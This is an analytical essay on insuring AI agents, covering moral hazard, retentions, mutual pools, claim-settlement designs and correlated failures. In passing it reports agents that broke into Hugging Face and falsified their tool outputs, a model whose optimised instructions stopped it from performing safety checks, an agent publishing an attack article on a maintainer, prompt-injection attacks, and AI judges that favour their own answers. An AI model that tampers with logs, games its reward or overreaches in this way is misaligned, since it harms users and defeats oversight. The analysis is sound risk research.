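Here *s*(*x*) is the money the operator has left after outcome *x*, *U*′ is the value it places on one more dollar, *f* is the probability of that outcome at care level *a*, *f*ₐ is the rate at which more care changes this probability, and λ and μ are constants. If μ were zero, the operator would have the same amount left whatever happened, which is full cover. Holmstrom proved that μ is positive when care is costly and hidden. The operator should therefore lose money after outcomes that suggest carelessness, and lose more when the evidence is stronger. In the example, a loss is twice as likely without care, while a quarter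 with no loss is almost equally likely either way (98% against 99%). So the contract should charge the operator for a loss and give it almost nothing for a quarter without one.

Records of what the operator did can be much better evidence of care than losses are. *On Moral Hazard and Insurance* (Shavell, 1979) analyses observable and unobservable care separately. If the insurer sees everything, it can make cover conditional on care and drop the retention. Holmstrom showed that even imperfect information about care can make both sides better off. An insurer might, for example, check the logs in one quarter out of 20 and charge just over $400 if the clerk's approvals are missing. Skipping care then saves $20 but brings a slightly larger expected penalty, so the operator keeps paying the clerk even with full cover. But a logged approval doesn't show whether the clerk read the invoice. Parra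 and Winter likewise note that car insurance doesn't specify how attentive a driver must be.

The best form of retention depends on what the insured's care achieves. If care makes losses rarer without changing their size, Holmstrom's rule leads to a deductible. If it makes losses smaller, Parra and Winter report nearly the opposite, with full cover up to some level and partial cover above it. A deductible therefore suits a clerk who stops wrong payments. Spending caps and tested backups mostly keep losses small, so an operator responsible for maintaining them should bear part of any large loss.

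Future premiums can also encourage care if operators differ in hidden quality as well as hidden effort. Parra and Winter explain that a loss then lowers the insurer's opinion of the operator and raises the operator's later premiums. If operators differ only in hidden effort, repeating a one-year contract adds no incentive. In the earlier pool of safe and risky agents, one loss raised a newcomer's fair premium from $200 to $250 a quarter. The gap would stay near $50 for years, so it would take about 40 quarters to add up to the $2,000 that makes care worthwhile. An operator that expects to replace its agent within a year and start again with a clean record has only about $200 at stake.

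An operator with few assets may have no reason to be careful even without insurance. If it owns $1,500 and can walk away from any larger debt, it would pay at most 15% of a $10,000 loss, which is below the 20% threshold.

In Hu and Chen's model, the agent stays honest if

*S*ₐ + *V* > *G*,

where *S*ₐ is the agent's stake, *V* is the value of its future business and *G* is its gain from misbehaving. The insurer's stake doesn't appear because the agent doesn't lose it. This condition suits deliberate fraud that is certain to cause a loss and to come to light. It is far too weak for carelessness. Skipping care gains the operator $20 but causes an extra loss in only one quarter out of 100, so a stake of $21 would satisfy the formula while the operator actually needs $2,000 at risk.

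Hu and Chen also assume that every party is indifferent to risk. Holmstrom notes that moral hazard is avoidable in that case, since each party can bear its own losses. Such a party would want an insurer only if it lacked the money to post a stake itself.

### Whether agents respond to being insured

No published experiment appears to have compared the risks language-model agents take on the same task with and without insurance. Hu and Chen list this measurement among the evaluations their proposal still needs. *Shared losses reduce sensitivity to risk* provides some laboratory evidence about people. Participants chose between certain and risky rewards, and they tolerated more risk when they believed another party would share the losses.

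The closest experiment with AI agents tests whether they pay for care that mainly benefits someone else. Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, had agents choose between a sure reward of 0.35 and a check that revealed a hidden danger in another agent's task. In one version, the other agent followed a script, so that checking always made the team succeed. The agent doing the check received a share α of the team's reward and paid a fee *k*. Checking was therefore profitable for it only if

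α > 0.35 + *k*.

GPT-5.6 Sol followed this rule almost exactly, never checking when the share was just below the threshold and always checking when it was just above. Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Ultra did much the same. Claude Opus 4.8 also changed its behaviour near the threshold, but it still checked in 46% of the cases where doing so cost it money. Fable 5 checked in 98% of those cases, although it answered every question about the payoffs correctly. A retention could therefore influence some models' behaviour directly if the agent itself had to pay it.

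Fable 5 was less reliably careful when both agents chose freely than in the scripted version. It checked in 56% of episodes when there was no fee for checking, in about 6% when the fee was 0.15, and in none when the fee was 0.40. An insurer that had seen only the scripted version would have greatly overestimated how careful the model is.

Malenfant also found a problem with rewarding results alone. An automatic method rewrote the instructions of another model, Muse Spark 1.1, to raise its score. Team success rose from 22% to 100%, but the share of episodes with checks fell from 51% to almost zero. The model had learned that the option with the highest visible value was always the dangerous one. Success fell to 12.5% when Malenfant broke that pattern and to zero when he reversed it. A no-claims discount could similarly reward an operator for using a shortcut that works only until conditions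 change.

*The Role of Responsibility in AI's Strategic Risk-Taking* (DeAngelo, McCannon and Wyatt, 2026) comes closer to testing risk-taking, but its result depends on the prompt's wording. GPT-4o-mini, an older small model, chose between a safe payoff and a slightly higher one that required another player to take the same risk. It chose the risky option 61% of the time when playing for itself and 76% when its choice also affected a teammate. When neutral labels replaced the game's familiar names, the rates fell to 1% and 3%. When the researchers told the model that it was a man or a woman, it took less risk for the pair than for itself. The experiment also didn't test insurance, because the teammate didn't absorb any of the model's losses.

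Other experiments test whether agents become more careful after a penalty, and a retention is a kind of penalty. In *MemeEconomy* (2026), agents competed for points by choosing content to post. They chose the most harmful type in 63% of rounds after a removal and 35% after a clean round. This gap may partly reflect that the agents most inclined to post harmful content also had the most posts removed. But nine of the ten agents would have scored higher without their harmful choices, so they hadn't learned from the penalties to act in their own interest. In the simulated society of *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026), the median agent committed its next crime one game hour after a sanction. However, a single agent, which was instructed to create conflict, received 54 of the 57 sanctions, so the result is mostly evidence about that agent rather than agents in general.

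*How to Count AIs* (2026) argues, in contrast, that competent agents respond to liability, provided that it affects their goals and they learn about it while working. The two positions are compatible because the agent that wanted conflict knew about the sanctions, but they didn't interfere with its goal. An operator can give its agent a goal that includes avoiding losses, and has a reason to do so if it bears part of them. An insurer should therefore bill the operator, at least until someone tests agents' responses directly. A researcher could do this cheaply by giving an agent the same payments to process in every run, telling it in half of the runs that an insurer will cover any loss, and counting how often it checks an invoice.

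### Sharing losses in a mutual

In a mutual whose *N* members split every loss equally, each member bears 1/*N* of its own loss. Care saves a member $100/*N* a quarter and costs $20, so it is worth paying for only in a pool of up to five members. In a pool of 1,000, it saves the member ten cents. If nobody takes care, each member pays $200 a quarter on average, compared with $120 if everybody does. All members would therefore gain from an agreement to be careful, but in a pool of more than five, each could save a little more by breaking it.

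Lee and Ligon (2001) found that members of this kind of pool make some effort even when the pool reimburses losses in full, because each member pays part of its own claim through its contribution. Under certain assumptions about how members value money, effort falls toward zero as the pool grows. Lee and Ligon suggest that moral hazard may therefore set a best size for a pool.

A retention that grows with the pool removes this limit. von Bieberstein, Feess and colleagues (2017), in *Moral Hazard, Risk Sharing, and the Optimal Pool Size*, write the share of its own loss that a member effectively bears as

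β = α + (1 − α)/*N*,

where α is now the retention and the other term is the member's part of what the pool pays. Setting β to 20% gives the retention that keeps members careful in the example:

| Members | Share of own loss with no retention | Quarterly saving from care | Retention needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | $20 | None |
| 10 | 10% | $10 | 11.1% |
| 100 | 1% | $1 | 19.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | $0.10 | 19.9% |

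For most common models of caution, von Bieberstein and colleagues find that β has to rise slightly as the pool grows. A large pool makes very bad outcomes less likely, so a member's own loss hurts it less and gives it less reason to be careful. They prove that better risk sharing always outweighs this effect, so larger pools are better if administration costs nothing, members can enforce the contract, and their losses are independent.

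Whether members' failures are independent matters for how careful they are, as well as for the pool's solvency. Suppose a faulty update costs 999 members of an equal-sharing pool $10,000 each, while the one remaining member tests the update first and avoids the loss. That member still owes $9,990, only $10 less than if it had failed too. Without a retention, the part of a loss that a member bears itself, a mutual gives its members almost no reason to test updates, though such testing would help most against a common shock.

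### When peers insure the retention

Even a well-chosen retention fails if the operator can insure it elsewhere. Richard Arnott and Joseph Stiglitz studied this problem in *Moral Hazard and Nonmarket Institutions* (1991), where insured people also help friends and relatives who have losses, and the insurer can't see this help. They found that the help is beneficial if the helpers can see perfectly how careful people are, but if they can't see this any better than the insurer can, their help displaces some of the market insurance and leaves everyone worse off.

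In the example, the main insurer leaves 20% of each loss, or $2,000, with the operator. A group of other operators then privately agrees to cover half of that:

| | No peer cover | Peers can't observe care | Peers pay only if the member took care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss left with a careful member | $2,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Loss left with a careless member | $2,000 | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| Does care pay? | Yes, just | No | Yes |
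| Chance of a loss | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| Main insurer's expected cost | $80 | $160 | $80 |

When peers can't observe care, taking care saves an operator $10 but costs it $20, so the operator stops taking care. At first this doesn't hurt the operators. Each pays an $80 premium, $20 in expected losses of its own and $20 towards other operators' losses, for the same total of $120 as before. If several peers share the cover, each operator also replaces a rare large bill with smaller ones, so even cautious operators have a reason to agree to the arrangement. The main insurer bears all of the extra $80 per operator until it raises its premium, and then each operator pays $200.

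The insurer could instead raise the retention to 40%. If peers still covered half, the member would again bear 20% and take care. But a small group would then carry risk that a large insurer can spread more cheaply, and nothing would stop the peers from covering more. AI agents could make the problem worse if their operators let them make these side deals automatically, in seconds. A register of policies would help only if it included the side deals.

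Peers who can observe care can encourage it by paying only careful members. A careful member then expects to lose $10 and spends $20 on care, for a total of $30, while a careless one expects to lose $40. Peers can also share more than half of the retention. If ten members split one another's $2,000 retentions equally and pay only for careful members, each still expects to pay $20 a quarter, but the standard deviation of that payment falls from about $199 to $63.

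The group as a whole must still have enough at stake. Suppose the main insurer trusts these checks and cuts the retention to 10%. Care now costs $20 per member but saves the group only $10 per member. Members who can see one another's logs could then agree to skip care, and the insurer would pay for most of the resulting losses.

Someone must also do the checking. A check that keeps one member careful saves the ten-member group $20 a quarter, but the member who does the check gets only $2 of that. A person wouldn't review a quarter's logs for $2, but software might. The software would need to catch what the agent being checked missed, which is doubtful when both run on the same base model.

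Stiglitz (1990), in *Peer Monitoring and Credit Markets*, credits peer monitoring with much of the financial success of the Grameen Bank of Bangladesh, which lends to groups whose members face a penalty if one of them fails to repay. He also points out that the arrangement moves risk from the bank to neighbours who are less able to bear it. A small operator that guarantees another's agent would be in the same position as those neighbours.

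Insurers can become careless when they pass losses on to reinsurers. Reinsurers choose between monitoring them and tying premiums to losses, depending on what monitoring costs. *Moral Hazard in Reinsurance Markets* (Doherty and Smetters, 2005) found in US data that reinsurers monitored insurers in their own corporate group, where monitoring was cheaper, and tied premiums to losses for outside insurers. If software makes it cheap to monitor strangers, a pool of agents could rely more on monitoring and less on making each agent bear part of its own losses.

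Peer pressure among agents may not work as it does among people. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) compares human and AI players in a game where four participants can contribute to a shared pot. The option to punish one another raised people's contributions in the last round by about 12 tokens out of 20, but lowered the AI agents' contributions by between 0.25 and 2.32. Seeing other agents' work can even spread bad habits, as Vaid's experiments with cheating teammates showed. So operators should probably watch and penalize one another, using agents only to read logs.

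### Copies of the same agent

A thousand human clerks will vary in how careful they are, but a thousand copies of one agent, with the same instructions and tools, may all skip the same check. If each clerk were careless half of the time and each loss were $10,000, the pool's expected claims would be about $150,000 a quarter. If the copies all made the same choice, expected claims would be $100,000 if they were careful and $200,000 if they were careless.

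This uniformity makes carelessness easier to detect. An insurer covering 1,000 copies whose losses are otherwise independent would expect 10 claims a quarter if they are careful and 20 if they aren't. If it treats 15 or more claims as a sign of carelessness, it will be wrong about one time in ten. Collecting as much evidence from one agent's claims would take 1,000 quarters, or 250 years. The insurer can also audit one copy and learn something about all of them.

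Copies may also have a reason to cooperate that strangers lack. In the equal-sharing pool of 1,000, an agent that treats the others' choices as fixed sees a saving of ten cents from care. An agent that expects every copy to choose as it does compares a world where all take care and pay $120 with one where none do and pay $200. Taking care then looks $80 better. The writer Douglas Hofstadter called this way of thinking superrationality in the 1980s. It doesn't require certainty. If taking care makes an agent expect a fraction *r* of the other members to take care who otherwise wouldn't, care pays when

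*r* ≥ (0.2*N* − 1)/(*N* − 1),

which is 19.9% for a pool of 1,000. This is the same figure as the retention that the pool would otherwise need.

Many decision theorists reject the argument, because an agent's choice doesn't cause its copies to choose anything. Whatever the copies do, the agent saves $19.90 by skipping care. Moshe Tennenholtz avoided this dispute in 2004 by studying programs that can read one another's code. A program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself gives the others a direct reason to match it. Commercial agents are rarely exact copies, but Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues have since shown that cooperation is possible when players observe only a measure of how similar they are.

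This argument applies only to care that the agent itself takes, such as rereading an invoice. It doesn't extend to operators' decisions about whether to pay a clerk, because the operators are not copies of one another. Similarity also helps a mutual only because its members bear the losses. If an outside insurer has sold full cover at a fixed premium, joint care would cost each operator $20 and benefit only the insurer, at least until it adjusts its prices, so agents that reason together on their operators' behalf would agree to be careless.

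Current models do cooperate with their copies, but apparently for a different reason. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) put six copies of a model in a game that resembles a mutual insurer facing a disaster. Each player started with 40 units and could contribute to a common fund over ten rounds. If the fund fell short of 120, a catastrophe destroyed everyone's remaining money with a known probability. Each player's equal share of the target was 20 units, so a group was better off contributing only if this probability exceeded one half.

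Four of the five models paid roughly the equal share at every level of risk above zero, and four also contributed when there was no risk. Several could identify which strategy paid better at a given risk but didn't change their contributions accordingly. When Huynh and colleagues told the models that only their own payoff mattered, most contributed less at zero risk, but only GPT-5.6 Luna paid little at low risk and its equal share at high risk. This pattern looks more like a habit of splitting costs evenly than reasoning about copies, though no version of the game tested whether information about the copies affected contributions.

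Such a habit would keep a mutual's agents careful without any retention, but it may not last if operators choose their agents by cost. Within any one group, the player that contributed least always did best or tied, unless the catastrophe was certain and wiped out everyone. When Huynh and colleagues simulated agents that copied whichever model earned more, a population of six came to favour the model that contributed least. But in a population of 30 that mixed at random, a model that contributed exactly an equal share did best at moderate and high risk, because groups with enough such players avoided the catastrophe more often.

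## Posting collateral, paying claims and settling disputes

A retention keeps an operator careful only if someone can collect it, and cover is worth its price only if the insurer pays valid claims. Human insurers and their customers can turn to courts and regulators, but an agent that deals with strangers in seconds can't easily sue them. Designers therefore want the parties to lock up money in advance and let software release it under fixed rules. The two most developed designs are Insured Agents, which Hu and Chen proposed in December 2025, and the Agentic Risk Standard, from April 2026.

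### How Insured Agents settles a claim

The mechanism has four roles. A service agent does the work, an insurer backs it, a user hires it, and a verifier decides disputes for a fee. Suppose the service agent is the bookkeeping agent that sends $10,000 of a client's money to the wrong account. The steps are as follows, with illustrative amounts:

1. The insurer checks the agent, sells it a policy and locks up a stake of $10,000. The agent locks up $2,000 of its own as a retention. The policy fixes the exclusions, the admissible evidence, the deadlines and the route for disputes.
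2. The agent shows the client a signed proof of cover. The client can insist on a minimum amount or on particular insurers.
3. After the loss, the client files a claim with evidence and a small bond. The insurer reads the agent's private logs and either pays or refuses. If it refuses, the client can escalate by posting another bond of $500, which the insurer must match.
4. The verifier decides. If the claim is valid, the client receives $10,000 from the insurer's stake, with a possible contribution from the agent's. The losing side forfeits its bond and pays the verifier's $200 fee.

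Hu and Chen don't specify how the safety specialist, the finance specialist and the master insurer would divide a loss in the layered version. If a fraudster hides an instruction in an invoice and the agent pays him, the safety specialist can blame the spending limits and the finance specialist can blame the agent's vulnerability to hidden instructions. The client would need to be able to claim from the master insurer without waiting for the specialists to agree.

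### Testing the proof

Hu and Chen prove that their game has an equilibrium in which the agent is honest, the insurer pays valid claims and refuses invalid ones, and the user escalates only valid claims. The theorem has three conditions:

- access to justice: 2*L* + *B* > *F*
- solvency: *S*ᵢ ≥ *L*
- deterrence: *S*ₐ + *V* > *G*

Here *L* is the user's loss, *B* the bond for escalating, *F* the verifier's fee, *S*ᵢ the insurer's stake and *S*ₐ the agent's. *V* is the value of the agent's future business, and *G* is what the agent gains by misbehaving.

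The proof works backwards from the last decision. A user with a valid claim will escalate it because escalating is better for them than giving up. The insurer foresees this and pays at once. In the example, paying costs the insurer $8,000 after it keeps the agent's stake, while refusing and losing the dispute costs $10,700 plus some damage to its reputation. The agent foresees that a valid claim will succeed, so it stays honest.

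The access condition contains a mistake. The proof assigns a payoff of *L* + *B* − *F* to a user who escalates and wins, and −*L* to a user who gives up. This counts the loss twice, because the user has already lost *L* in both cases and winning only restores it and adds the insurer's bond, *B*. The proof also charges the fee, *F*, to a user who wins, although the rules say that the loser pays. If the winner does pay, the correct condition is *L* + *B* > *F*. With a $100 loss, a $20 bond and a $200 fee, the published condition holds (220 > 200), yet a user who escalates and wins ends up $180 worse off, compared with $100 for giving up. If the loser pays, escalating a valid claim is always worthwhile and the theorem doesn't need this condition.

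The theorem still holds after that correction, but it also requires every user to escalate. Real users may not have $500 to spare, or may doubt they can prove their claims when the agent and the insurer hold the logs. Leaving reputation aside, an insurer in the example saves money by refusing every claim if more than about a quarter of users with valid claims give up.

Hu and Chen also assume that the verifier never errs. A user who has lost nothing can escalate a false claim, risking $700 for a chance at $10,500. The user profits on average if the verifier wrongly upholds more than 6.25% of such claims.

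The solvency condition compares the insurer's stake with a single loss. An insurer that locks up $10,000 for each of 1,000 agents holds $10 million against expected claims of $100,000 a quarter, so pooling saves no capital. Using one stake to back many policies restores the saving, but meeting the condition then no longer guarantees payment when several claims arrive together.

As the previous section noted, the insurer's stake doesn't count towards deterrence. A new agent has little future business to lose, so nearly all the deterrence has to come from its deposit. Yet the mechanism was meant to spare agents large deposits. The insurer is supposed to make up for this by vetting agents carefully, but the game starts after it has sold the policy. The premium appears in none of the payoffs, so the theorem doesn't show which agents an insurer would accept or what it would charge them.

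### Separating the fee from the money at risk

*Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) proposes the Agentic Risk Standard (ARS), which separates the agent's fee from the rest of the money in a job. A third party holds the fee in escrow and releases it only after an evaluator confirms that the agent did the job. Escrow is enough for jobs such as a report or a slide deck, where the user can lose little more than the fee.

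Escrow doesn't help if the agent needs the user's money to do the work. Fortune (2026) gives the example of an agent that is supposed to change $10,000 into Canadian dollars but loses it on an unauthorized leveraged bet. For these jobs, ARS adds an optional underwriter, which charges a premium and may require the agent's operator to lock up collateral before the user's money moves. If the operator refuses to post collateral, the job goes ahead only if the user signs to accept the whole risk.

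In the paper's example, a user exchanges $10 for a $2 fee, and the underwriter asks for a $0.20 premium and $1 of collateral. If the agent loses all the money in a way the policy covers, the user gets the fee back and can claim up to $10. For a full $10 claim, $1 comes from the collateral and the underwriter pays the other $9. The premium therefore covers the underwriter's expected cost only if the chance of such a loss is below about 2.2%.

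ARS fixes the order of these steps and who must sign each one, but leaves pricing to the underwriter and judging to the evaluator. Hua, Peng and colleagues argue that the hard part is estimating risk, not settling claims, but ARS makes settlement look easier than it is by taking the evaluator's verdict as given. Two of the seven authors work at t54 Labs, which has raised $5 million to build identity and risk tools for agents, according to The Block's *Ripple, Franklin Templeton join $5 million seed round* (2026).

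### What the 5,000 simulated jobs show

To test the underwriting, Hua, Peng and colleagues simulated 5,000 jobs. The amount at risk averaged about $112, with a few much larger jobs, and the chance of failure averaged 15%. The underwriter charged

premium = *p̂* × (*M* − *D*) × (1 + λ),

where *p̂* is its estimate of the chance of failure, *M* the user's money, *D* the collateral and λ the loading, which is the margin added to the fair premium. Riskier jobs needed more collateral, and operators became less willing to post it as the amount rose. Users bought cover if it cost less than their own estimate of the expected loss.

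With accurate risk estimates and no loading (the markup on the fair premium), user losses fell by 61%, but the underwriter ended insolvent at −1,412. At a loading of 0.1, it ended at +3,419. Higher loadings deterred users, and at a loading of 1, which doubles the fair premium, the share who bought cover dropped from 45% to 13% and losses fell by only 24%.

Hua, Peng and colleagues conclude from the underwriter's final balance of −1,412 that a fair premium can't cover rare large losses. Insurers do need a loading, but this run is weak evidence for it. With accurate estimates and no loading, the model's underwriter breaks even on average by construction. Job sizes vary enough that chance alone could easily move the final balance by a few thousand in either direction, so another set of random draws might have produced a profit.

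The underwriter's worst result, −67,483, assumes that it missed every risk, which is more extreme than "underestimated risk" suggests. It therefore estimated the chance of failure as zero and gave cover away, and 82% of users took it. The final balance is the cost of their claims.

The 61% figure also overstates the benefit, because the simulation records a covered user's loss as zero regardless of the premiums the user paid or whether the underwriter has any money left. User losses fell by as much as 91% where the underwriter missed most of the risk and couldn't have paid the claims. Part of the benefit is more solid, since forfeited collateral comes from operators and the collateral requirement stopped some risky jobs. In the runs that varied the loading, stopping those jobs prevented between 12% and 23% of failures.

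Each job in the simulation fails or succeeds independently, so no single shock causes many jobs to fail at once. If one faulty update caused 100 average-sized covered jobs to fail, the bill could reach about $11,000 before collateral. That is more than three times what the underwriter earned from all 5,000 jobs at a loading of 0.1.

### Which harms software can settle

The simulation reveals the true outcome of every job, but real claims often begin with a disagreement about it. There is little to dispute when software can repair and measure the damage. *Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) presents a prototype called Recourse for such cases. Before an agent acts, a contract specifies what it may touch, how to repair any damage, which evidence counts and how to calculate the payout. If the agent deletes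 too many database records, for example, Recourse first restores a backup, then pays up to $1,000 for the records still missing and the downtime.

A claim goes to arbitration if the evidence is incomplete or the payout requires judgement. Recourse excludes leaked data, damaged reputations and irreversible transfers, because no one can put a reliable limit on such harm in advance. It would therefore refuse to pay the client whose $10,000 went to the wrong account, unless the bank could recall the payment.

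In simulations, Recourse cut uncompensated harm by about half compared with repairs alone. An ordinary escrow platform with the same payout rule achieved exactly the same result. Holding the money on a blockchain, as Recourse does, therefore helps only if the parties don't trust any one platform to hold it.

*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) describes a working system that pays the user a fixed sum for each proven breach, so nobody has to measure losses. The operator deposits a reserve and makes promises that a program can check, such as never paying a merchant outside an approved list. The system would pay the bookkeeping client if the wrong account wasn't on the list, but not if the agent overpaid a listed supplier while staying under the spending cap. Despite the system's name, nobody transfers any risk, because the operator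 funds its own reserve and there is no premium.

Two incidents show where such rules work. A stranger asked an agent called Lobstar Wilde for about $320, and it sent him tokens worth about $450,000 by its operator's estimate. A cap on payments would settle that claim without an inquiry into the agent's intent. Another agent responded to a rejected code contribution by publishing an article that the project's maintainer called a "hit piece". A log can prove that the agent published the article, but no simple rule can determine whether it was defamatory.

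Even clear rules can be hard to check. Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues ran their system on three sets of agent tasks, and it caught at least one breach in 63.6% of the runs that contained any. It caught 93% of successful attacks in AgentDojo, where outsiders try to trick an agent into actions such as sending them money, but only 18% of the runs with a breach in a set of airline and retail customer-service tasks. The customer-service figure was low largely because customers gave consent in ordinary conversation, which the program couldn't interpret. When the researchers changed the software so that agents recorded permissions in a fixed format, that figure rose to 60% and the overall figure to 79.8%.

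Three language models labeled two of the three task sets by vote. Their labels matched the human reviewers' labels on 51 of 60 sampled runs, so the detection rates are somewhat uncertain.

### Missing and altered logs

An agent's own account of what it did is poor evidence. Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues cite an investigation of OpenAI agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. The agents had altered what their tools reported in about 7% of the transcripts investigators reviewed. The operator may also have a reason to get rid of the logs, since the claim is usually against it.

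Their system makes changes to the records detectable. After each action, software running alongside the agent computes a hash, a short fingerprint of all the records so far, signs it and sends it to the user. If anyone later edits a record, the fingerprints no longer match. The software also sends a fingerprint before each action and waits for the user's program to store it, so the operator can't run an action and leave it out of the log. This adds less than 80 milliseconds per action and costs less than a cent per session.

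If the operator does not produce matching logs within three days, the verifier rules for the user. This puts the burden of proof on the operator, who controls the evidence. That seems right, but an operator whose server crashes could have to pay for a breach that never happened.

The signatures prove only that nobody has changed the log since the software wrote it. The operator must still install the software honestly, and the software can record only what each tool reports. The log can show that an agent ran a command on someone's computer, but not which files the command deleted.

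Bindschaedler and colleagues grade evidence by who vouches for it:

| Who vouches for the record | Example | How the claim settles |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone who replays the action against public data | A payment on a public blockchain | Automatically, unless someone challenges it |
| The company whose service the agent used | A deletion record signed by the database host | Automatically, unless someone challenges it |
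| The operator's own software | A log entry signed by the agent's software | Arbitration |
| The claimant | A written account of the loss | The contract's default rule |

The prototype's tests produced only records signed by the operator's software, because the researchers ran the databases themselves. To settle private losses automatically, database hosts and cloud companies would have to sign records of what agents do, which the prototype doesn't yet support. *A2A-CaseVerify* (2026) notes that when a job crosses several organizations, some of the agents and services that hold the records may be unavailable by the time of a dispute. It proposes linking the records in advance so that a verifier can check them offline.

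### False claims and collusion

A checking program that raises false alarms also encourages false claims. In the tests by Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, the system reported a breach in 6.7% of clean runs, and in 7.4% after the change to the software. In one case, a user asked an agent to email hotel details to his wife and gave her address, but the system raised an alarm because the address wasn't on the structured list. A user who filed claims on clean runs at random would profit on average unless the bond for filing was at least 7% to 8% of the payout, or $720 to $800 for a payout of $10,000. A user who could work out which clean runs trigger an alarm would profit however large the bond was.

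Staged losses are harder to stop, because the breach is real. Suppose one person controls both the bookkeeping agent and its client. The agent sends the client's $10,000 to an account that person also owns, and the client claims on the policy. The person collects $10,000 from the insurer and loses the agent's $2,000 stake, for a profit of nearly $8,000 after a premium of perhaps $80. In Hu and Chen's theorem, collusion raises the agent's gain *G* to the full payout. Deterring a new agent would then require a deposit as large as its cover, and an operator that could afford this would have little need for an insurer.

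An insurer and an agent can also collude against clients. If they steal $10,000 from one client and forfeit a $10,000 stake, they gain nothing. But if the agent shows the same proof of cover to ten clients and steals $10,000 from each, the pair keeps $90,000. Clients could protect themselves by checking how much cover the insurer has already sold against its stake. Hu and Chen list collusion between insurers and agents as an open problem. In their design, the agent keeps its logs in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that the processor's owner shouldn't be able to alter, but they acknowledge that such hardware has flaws.

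The reserve in Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues' system has a similar weakness. An operator that knows how to make its own agent break a promise can do so in sessions where it is also the user, file claims before anyone else does, and empty the reserve into its own wallet. Users can inspect the reserve before they start a job, but they can't stop it from being emptied before the job is finished. The theft would be public, so an operator could do this only once under a name whose reputation it valued.

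Recourse relies on outsiders to catch false claims. A claim succeeds unless someone challenges it in time, and a successful challenger wins the claimant's bond. If both sides post $100 and checking a claim costs $20, a challenge pays only if the challenger is more than 60% sure that the claim is false. Small claims may therefore attract no challengers. When Bindschaedler and colleagues simulated inflated claims that nobody challenged, losses rose to about five times their normal level. When challengers colluded, the system wrongly rejected 58% of claims. The researchers programmed in these worst cases, so the results show how much the design depends on honest challengers but don't estimate how often it would fail.

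Someone can also corrupt the evaluator who acts as judge. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security in commerce between agents, describes four ways to do this: bribe the evaluator, flood the pool of evaluators with fake identities, run both the evaluator and the seller, or substitute a different evaluator at the moment of assignment.

### Judges that share a base model with the parties

An honest AI judge may still favour one side. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight recent models answer 620 questions from practising doctors and then rank all eight answers without seeing who wrote them. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the other models ranked them, by 1.22 places on average. These rankings are of the same answers, so better answers can't explain the gap. The gap appeared with names hidden and shrank only slightly when they were revealed,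 so hiding the parties' identities from a judge wouldn't remove the bias.

The bias can extend to other models in the same family. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) compared four older families of open-weight models, with no model judging its own answers. Support for an answer was still 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points higher when the judge came from the same family. Much of this seems to reflect familiar wording, since judges found text from their own family easier to predict. Changing the mix of judges altered 18.5% of outcomes relative to a balanced panel. The order of the answers mattered even more, with the judge picking a different winner in 55.4% of cases when the same two answers swapped places. This is a good reason to run the judge twice on each claim, once with each side first.

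Some studies find a family bias, but *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found no significant effect in answers from three models in several languages. None of these experiments involved insurance claims. Settling a dispute over a logged payment requires less subjective judgment than ranking medical answers, so the bias might be smaller. It would probably matter most when the judge must weigh an agent's written explanation against a customer's complaint.

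A shared base model creates another problem, even if the judge is impartial. If an agent pays the wrong amount because it misread an invoice, a judge built on the same model may misread the invoice the same way and conclude that the payment was correct. How often different models make the same mistakes has to be measured, but a copy of the agent is plainly a poor check on it. Ansari and colleagues recommend panels drawn from several model families. That may be difficult in a dispute where the customer's assistant, the service agent and the insurer already use three of the few leading families.

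Some evidence suggests that language models can decide disputes about public facts. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (2026) tested models on disputed bets from the prediction market Polymarket, where holders of a crypto token called UMA vote on the outcome. The models' decisions closely matched the final votes. This shows that the models can predict what the voters will decide, which is useful if the voters are usually right. The result is less relevant to insurance claims, where the important evidence is often private.

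Existing practice has moved towards having human experts decide claims. Nexus Mutual, whose members cover one another against losses in crypto systems, once let members vote on claims if they had staked its token. According to Nexus Mutual's *Claim Assessment*, experts have decided every claim since November 2025. In the standard process, the claimant pays a deposit of 0.05 ether. A committee of three publicly named assessors has 72 hours to vote, and two votes are enough to approve the claim. The committee publishes a summary of each claim and its assessment on a forum, according to Nexus Mutual's *Claims History*.

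## Estimating how many agents will fail together

The example in the first section compared 1,000 agents whose losses were independent with 1,000 that all failed because of one faulty update. A real pool lies between these extremes. To estimate where it lies, an insurer has to know what the agents share and what happens to them when the shared part fails.

### Causes of joint loss

Trout and colleagues (July 2026) trace joint losses to single points of failure (components that many agents depend on), outside events that hurt even agents with no component in common, and agents' effects on one another. The table lists the main causes.

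| Cause | How it reaches many agents | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed model update | The provider changes the model for all its customers | One well-known case in 2025, with no loss figures |
| Provider outage or withdrawal | Agents stop, or switch to another model | A forced withdrawal in June 2026, with no loss figures |
| Shared tool or cloud service | One bug or outage affects every agent that uses it | Researchers found most known bugs before anyone exploited them at scale |
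| Vulnerability common to many models | An attacker reuses one method everywhere | Demonstrations by researchers |
| Court ruling | Many operators become liable for the same kind of mistake | A precedent in 1980s liability insurance, none yet for agents |
| Agents reacting to one another | One agent's action changes what others do | Experiments and minor incidents |

These causes produce losses at different speeds. In an outage, agents fail at the same moment and their operators soon notice. After a flawed update, the agents keep working, and each one causes a loss only when it meets a case the new version handles badly. The claims may arrive over weeks and look unrelated at first.

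Even when an operator diversifies its agents, they can still fail together if they share tools or cloud services. Trout and colleagues estimate that Amazon, Microsoft and Google supply roughly 60% of the cloud capacity that agents run on, so a firm that splits its agents between two model providers may still have them all on one cloud. Trout and colleagues also mention a vulnerability that could have leaked customer data from every agent built on Salesforce's Agentforce platform.

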